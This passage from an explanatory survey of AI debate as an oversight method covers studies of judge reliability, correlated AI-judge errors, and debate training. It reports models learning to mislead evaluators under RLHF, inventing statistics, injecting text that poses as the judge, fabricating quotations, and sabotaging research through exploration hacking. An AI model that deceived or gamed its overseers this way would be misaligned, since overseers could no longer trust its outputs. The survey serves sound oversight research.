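Neither arguing for a theory nor arguing against it had a consistent advantage, except when the model had to be accurate. The case against a theory did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard it moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

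Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, partly because it sometimes argued against them instead. But it still raised belief in them a little, by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A rule that lets debaters use only verified facts would therefore remove some but not all misleading arguments.

After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants talked to a second model that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. The second model did much of what an opponent in a debate would do. However, the researchers also told participants that the first model had misled them, and nobody could tell a judge that in a real debate.

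### Judges who expect the AI to be right

Costello and colleagues chose undecided people, but people supervising a capable AI system may expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied overseers who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Confirmation bias could make them too ready to accept the model's answer.

In the first study, 192 people questioned a model about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions, and the people who consulted it were right on 71%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not clearly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the other half on the questions the model had got wrong. That comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs confirmation.

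In the second study, 106 people answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a checklist that GPT-4 had written. The checklist did not help, and both groups were right about 74% of the time, no better than GPT-4 itself. On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any confirmation of a detail as support for the conclusion.

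Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two were more accurate than everyone in the main study, but two others were less accurate than almost everyone in it. With so few people, the result shows only that seeing GPT-4's answer did not obviously help.

These results are a reason to hide the model's preferred answer from the judge, which is possible if the debaters are assigned sides. Hiding it does not help if the judge can guess it, for example when the question is whether the model itself is safe.

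### When more judges make things worse

Whether using more judges makes up for their unreliability depends on whether their errors are random or systematic. A random error is one that a judge might not repeat tomorrow, or that another judge might not make. Systematic errors are predictable and go in the same direction across judges.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how voting can reduce random errors. If every judge is right more than half the time and they err independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict. For three judges who are each right with probability *p*,

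probability that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three judges are each right 65% of the time, their majority verdict will be right about 72% of the time. But if each is right 45% of the time, the majority will be right about 43% of the time. With 101 judges, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time in the first case and about 16% in the second.

A good average can hide this danger. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, where something misleads them. Their average is 65%, as before, but a majority vote of three judges will be right only 66% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 51%. The majority of the 101 judges will get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong.

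### AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges on a panel seem to make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators chose counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. If the models had erred independently, it would have been right about 94% of the time.

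Kohli used a formula from survey sampling to calculate how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above 2.6.

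Agreement among the models was therefore weak evidence. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Giving better judges more weight hardly helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Some of these shared errors may have been defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But on a test with definite answers, Kohli found that the nine models together were still worth only two independent votes.

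Models from different companies still made similar errors, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also found that mixed panels did worse than independent judges would have. Asking one model the same question several times was even less useful, because its errors had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97.

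Extra judges sometimes help. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes panels that discussed which steps in a piece of reasoning were faulty. A panel of leading models scored about the same with two members as with five, because GPT-5.4 effectively decided the verdict. But a panel of smaller models fell from 80.8 to 73.5 points when it was reduced to two. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), by contrast, three-member juries of small models improved accuracy by only 0.06 points, and debate among the judges lowered it. However, those judges could see the correct answer while they graded, so a jury had less to add.

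A single bad judge is easier to deal with. *RoPoLL* presents a proof that one corrupted judge can distort an ordinary average without limit, and a method that tolerates corruption in up to half the jury. The median illustrates the idea. If four judges score an answer 6, 6, 7 and 7 out of 10 and a corrupted fifth gives it 0, the average falls from 6.5 to 5.2, but the median falls only to 6. No such method can help if most of the jury makes the same mistake.

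### Allowing for errors in unknown places

In 2025 Irving proposed a form of debate in which the honest side can win only if its argument would survive a certain number of human errors. He models the human judge as an oracle that receives a question and returns an answer, which may vary at random. Asking the same question repeatedly removes the random errors. For systematic errors, he assumes people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, *ε*, but nobody knows which.

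Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a share *ε* of questions as ones people get wrong. Whenever the debate depends on a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions up to that share.

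Suppose Alice claims that most studies support a drug, because 400 of 600 do. People have to judge each study, and Bob may overturn 5% of their judgments. He can overturn 30 of the favourable ones, but the remaining 370 are still a majority, so Alice wins. If she instead offers a proof in which all 100 steps must be right, Bob has to overturn only one, so she loses even if her proof is sound. As in prover-estimator debate, true claims that rest on fragile arguments do badly.

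Bob could not list every question he might want to mark. Irving therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob, asking it about each question as it comes up, and resetting it every time. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions would show whether it marks too many.

But the error rate in a random sample depends on which questions it is drawn from. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while debaters learn to steer towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. And if the 1% limit applies to a million everyday questions, Bob can mark 10,000 of them, possibly including every question that matters to this debate. The designers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters put to people. They can observe these questions, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

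Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could set *ε* by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer to check people's answers against. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers. If experts rechecked 300 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes, we could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. But this would cover only mistakes the experts could recognise, on questions like those sampled.

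Irving also suggested raising *ε* until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little. This would give the designers as much protection as possible while still allowing useful progress, but that might be less than they need.

### Would a more diverse jury help?

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), which Liu and colleagues cite, is about the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries. The benefits depend on jurors making different mistakes. If a jury included both sceptics and people with mainstream views about COVID-19, like the participants in Rahman and colleagues' study, some of their errors would probably cancel out.

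A weakness that every juror shares lowers a jury's accuracy more than a single judge's. Suppose each juror has a 55% chance of siding with the truth, and a misleading style lowers this by 8.6 percentage points. A single judge's accuracy falls from 55% to about 46%, while the accuracy of 11 independent jurors who vote by majority falls from 63% to 40%.

For AI judges, variety may be more useful in discussion than in voting. Carro and colleagues found that correct minorities were better at resisting the majority in mixed panels than in panels of identical models. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges were right 78.5% of the time with human-like personas and 69.8% without them.

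*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several related ideas as open questions, including weighting judges by their confidence, pooling their verdicts, letting them talk first and giving them more time. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that giving judges more time could backfire, since people in their second study became surer of wrong answers with the extra time.

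### Can judges learn to resist?

Judges might do better if they recognised manipulation. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the 88 people who correctly identified which side used a slanted style had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people were asked about the slant after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

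People who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help, at least with detective stories. But more careful readers may also have been more likely to notice such evidence.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to each objection. They note that similar measures have made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent. Greater consistency would reduce random error, but judges may still make the same mistakes as each other. Nobody has yet tested such a checklist on these debates.

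Some errors are easier to remove by changing the procedure than by training the judge. For example, Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the speaking order, which is worthwhile even with capable AI judges. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the smallest model they tested changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, still changed 15%.

*Can we trust the judge?* proposes training debaters to exploit known human biases so that designers can find the weak points. It also proposes modelling human judges with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a judge tells true claims from false ones and how readily the judge accepts claims in general. For example, one judge might accept 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and another 60% and 20%. On the theory's standard measure, they are equally good at telling true from false, but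 the first accepts claims more readily. Designers could correct for that by asking the first judge to require stronger evidence. But if a misleading style makes a judge less able to tell true from false, a stricter standard won't restore that ability.

Judges can also look for inconsistencies. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's initial answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, people noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer this time.

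This supports active questioning and fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helped judges who checked a critic's objections instead of accepting them on authority. However, Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or has consistent false beliefs. Cross-examination has the same limit.

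## What do models learn when they are trained to win debates?

Few of the debaters in these experiments had practised on their judges, as models do when they are trained to win debates. If a model happens to mislead the judge with a phrase in a single debate, one verdict goes wrong. During training, however, the win earns a reward, which makes the model more likely to use that phrase in thousands of later debates.

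Suppose a judge normally accepts 5% of false solutions, but accepts 60% of those that include the phrase "by a well-known theorem". If only one false solution in a hundred includes this phrase, the judge accepts fewer than 6% overall and seems reliable. If training then teaches the model to use the phrase in every solution, the same judge will accept 60% of the false ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns more reward without doing the intended task any better.

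Whether training a model to win debates also makes it honest therefore depends on which is easier to learn, being right or persuading the particular judge by other means.

### Unintended sophistry

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on people's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training teaches models to mislead people. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to check the answer against the text. Another model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one.

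During training, the reward came from automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the texts, these were models trained to imitate people's judgments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people had tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their work more often and judged it less accurately. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

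| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Texts, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Nobody had told the models to deceive, so Wen and colleagues call the result unintended sophistry. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, the model made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programs the models wrote also became harder to read, so people relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed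 every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the tests in the full set.

The deception was also hard to detect from the model's internal activity. One detection method did little better than guessing on these programs, though it had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

The results for texts are weaker evidence than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the texts so short during training that in 86% to 88% of cases too little remained to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward never saw the text. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly, training could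 reward it only for making its answers sound correct.

They then gave both models the whole text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back almost to chance. The reward hacking did not return, so the cuts alone do not explain the original result.

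Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings, and without human evaluators. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design, and Chandna's team accepts that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead. People did accept more wrong answers from Wen's trained models, but we don't know how often ordinary training would have this effect. The dispute suggests we should expect it when plausible wrong answers earn the same reward as right ones. A person supervising a system that knows more than they do may well be unable to tell the two apart.

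### Adding an opponent

An opponent might expose invented statistics, which would make inventing them a less effective way to win. Arnesen, Rein and Michael ran an early test of this idea in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained a small Llama 3 model to debate copies of itself about texts the judge could not read. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches and the debate continued from both. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the side the model was arguing.

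Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to win debates in front of a judge. The trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. They also trained a consultant to persuade the same judge without an opponent. The consultant became more persuasive too, but the judge became no more accurate.

The debater learned to quote nearly twice as much of the text. The consultant, if anything, quoted less, and almost all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. A different AI judge, not used in training, ranked the successive versions of the debater almost exactly as the original judge did. It agreed much less with the original judge about the consultants, which suggests that they had learned to exploit that judge's quirks.

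Refutation seems to have mattered little. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading side-by-side speeches by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent helps mainly by letting the judge compare both sides' evidence and by making tricks less rewarding during training.

### A generator, a critic and a fixed judge

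In August 2026, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, the generator, solved competition-style mathematics problems. The same model also served as the critic, arguing that each solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest.

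Training changed the generator and critic but not the judge. The team knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results of this training. For comparison, it trained one generator with the same judge and no critic, and another that was rewarded for true answers.

The team measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

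MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

The judge accepts *TP* right solutions and *FP* wrong ones, and rejects *TN* wrong solutions and *FN* right ones. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's coefficient is 0.69. If the generator then learns to make the judge accept 24 of the wrong ones, its reward rises because the judge now accepts 87 solutions instead of 69. But the coefficient falls to 0.14, and the number of right solutions is still 70.

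Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while the judge became less reliable, and the generator's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers.

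A gain of two points is small, and the team's estimate that debate was almost certainly better is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The team considers it more important that accuracy did not collapse afterwards. Developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point.

The generator trained without a critic learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator trained with a critic did not end up with these habits, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

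The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward came only from votes against the generator.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs, the critic's objections grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. The team then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the two sides balanced. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge.

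The 150-word limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake, and it removes only one way of exploiting the judge. When the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and allowing it fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to invent quotations and accuse the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge, but the replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

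Another experiment suggests why tricks can spread so easily. With only a fifth of the training problems, the generator trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The generator trained on the judge's votes showed a much smaller gap between its rewards on new and practised problems. This may be because a trick that exploits a weakness in the judge can work on any problem, whereas a mathematical method helps only with some.

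The team also told the generator to give wrong answers. It soon stopped following the instruction during training, presumably because solving the problems was an easier way to win. This is encouraging, but overriding an instruction is a milder test than removing a goal that the model has learned and acts to preserve.

In a separate test, the team trained the critic on the true answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

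### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Their generator also became more accurate, but their critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the last speech, when the generator could no longer reply.

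A generator can improve while its judge deteriorates, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. If a judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most of the right ones, but a right solution still earns four times as much reward on average. Training therefore still favors right solutions, even though the judge's verdicts are unreliable.

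The two experiments differ in several ways. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells's debaters could already solve most of their easier problems, which is probably why the researchers restricted how long the models could reason. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models, so both the solutions and the criticism had room to improve. The team also imposed the word limit, which may have mattered most, because Kenton's critic dominated the judge without it. Giving the critic the last word can't explain the whole difference, since Kenton's critic also had it in the main experiment.

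Guan and Hou trained models with prover-estimator debate and carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but the incentives still went wrong. These experiments show that debate training can work, but they don't yet show which rules make it reliable.

### An argument from winning to honesty

Even if debate training works well, developers would need a reason to trust the resulting model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a possible safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The paper uses "honest" to mean giving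 correct answers.

| Claim | What would support it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible | A proof that such players can exist, and signs that training has stopped bringing gains | A way to show that the model has not avoided strategies that would earn more |
| A model that plays this well is wrong in only a small share of cases | A proof about the debate rules, and tests of human judges | Evidence that judges rarely make systematic errors, and that small errors do not change conclusions |
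| Its error rate stays low in use | Continued training on debates about its work | Proof that the updates come often enough |
| So few errors cannot cause a disaster | An analysis of what the agent could do from its data centre | Assurance that it cannot spread sabotage over many papers |

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might withhold a decisive counterargument to keep people from learning it. Training can't reward an argument the debater never makes, so developers might see its performance level off and wrongly conclude that it was debating as well as it could.

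One possible check is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding much back. But Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap. They also admit that it is mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main obstacle.

Kenton's team found some evidence for the first claim by pitting earlier and later versions of its debaters against each other. Both sides had roughly stopped improving about 40% of the way through training. But accuracy was still lower than with training on true answers, so the plateau does not show that they were debating as well as they could.

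For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out during training, but systematic errors to train the model to be wrong. They suggest testing judges on questions with known answers, but acknowledge that the results might not apply to other questions. They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They leave a placeholder for evidence that small errors would not change the conclusions, a kind of stability that prover-estimator debate also requires.

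The last two claims limit where the argument applies. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and at most 1% are bad, it can take up to ten bad ones. Buhl and colleagues assume those ten could be the most harmful possible, so the developers must show that no ten actions could do unacceptable harm. Continued training helps only if mistakes made between updates are also tolerable, so it could not protect against a system that can cause a catastrophe with a single mistake.

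Buhl and colleagues do not consider the argument strong with current techniques. Its value at present is to show which evidence is missing.

### Tasks without an answer key

Three of the four people who wrote the sketch later helped write *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). *Automated Alignment* warns about the kind of work the sketch was meant to cover, in which AI agents research how to make their successors safe. Much of this work lacks clear criteria for success, and human judgment about it is often systematically wrong. For example, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether a new model is hiding its goals.

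Bowkis and colleagues argue that such research could be dangerously misleading even if the agents were not trying to sabotage it. If training rewards work that reviewers approve, it removes only the mistakes they notice. In many fields, later experiments would expose the rest, but here developers might discover a mistake only after deploying an unsafe system.

Debate can divide a large question into smaller ones, but some of those may still require judgment. The answers are also hard to combine. Suppose ten studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, that chance could be one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing debate methods have no satisfactory way to account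 for errors that are linked like this.

They argue this without experimental results, and they think debate may still help if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original. Nobody has established how often that is true.

Much of this difficulty doesn't arise in mathematics. Kenton's judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own, so it could often check an objection by doing the calculation. A judge who must decide whether an experiment is relevant has no calculation to repeat, and may find a confident but unsound objection much harder to dismiss. The researchers also had the true answers, which let them see that the generator without a critic was getting worse. Without those answers, its rising reward would have looked like progress, and they could not have confirmed that their word limit kept the judge reliable.

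The results also reflect only final answers, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct. In a safety assessment, bad reasoning could be disastrous even if the conclusion happened to be true.

Testing debate on mathematics may have made it look worse than it is, because Kenton's judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Finding a flaw in the reasoning did not settle that, so the judge might still have had to solve the problem. A critic could be more useful on tasks where a single flaw is enough to reject a piece of work.

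Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments with tasks that experts can judge but novices can't, and with finished research too recent for the models to have learned about. Researchers could train debaters with novices as judges and use the experts' verdicts only to measure the results. This would test debate on questions that require judgment, though only where experts can be trusted to know the answer.
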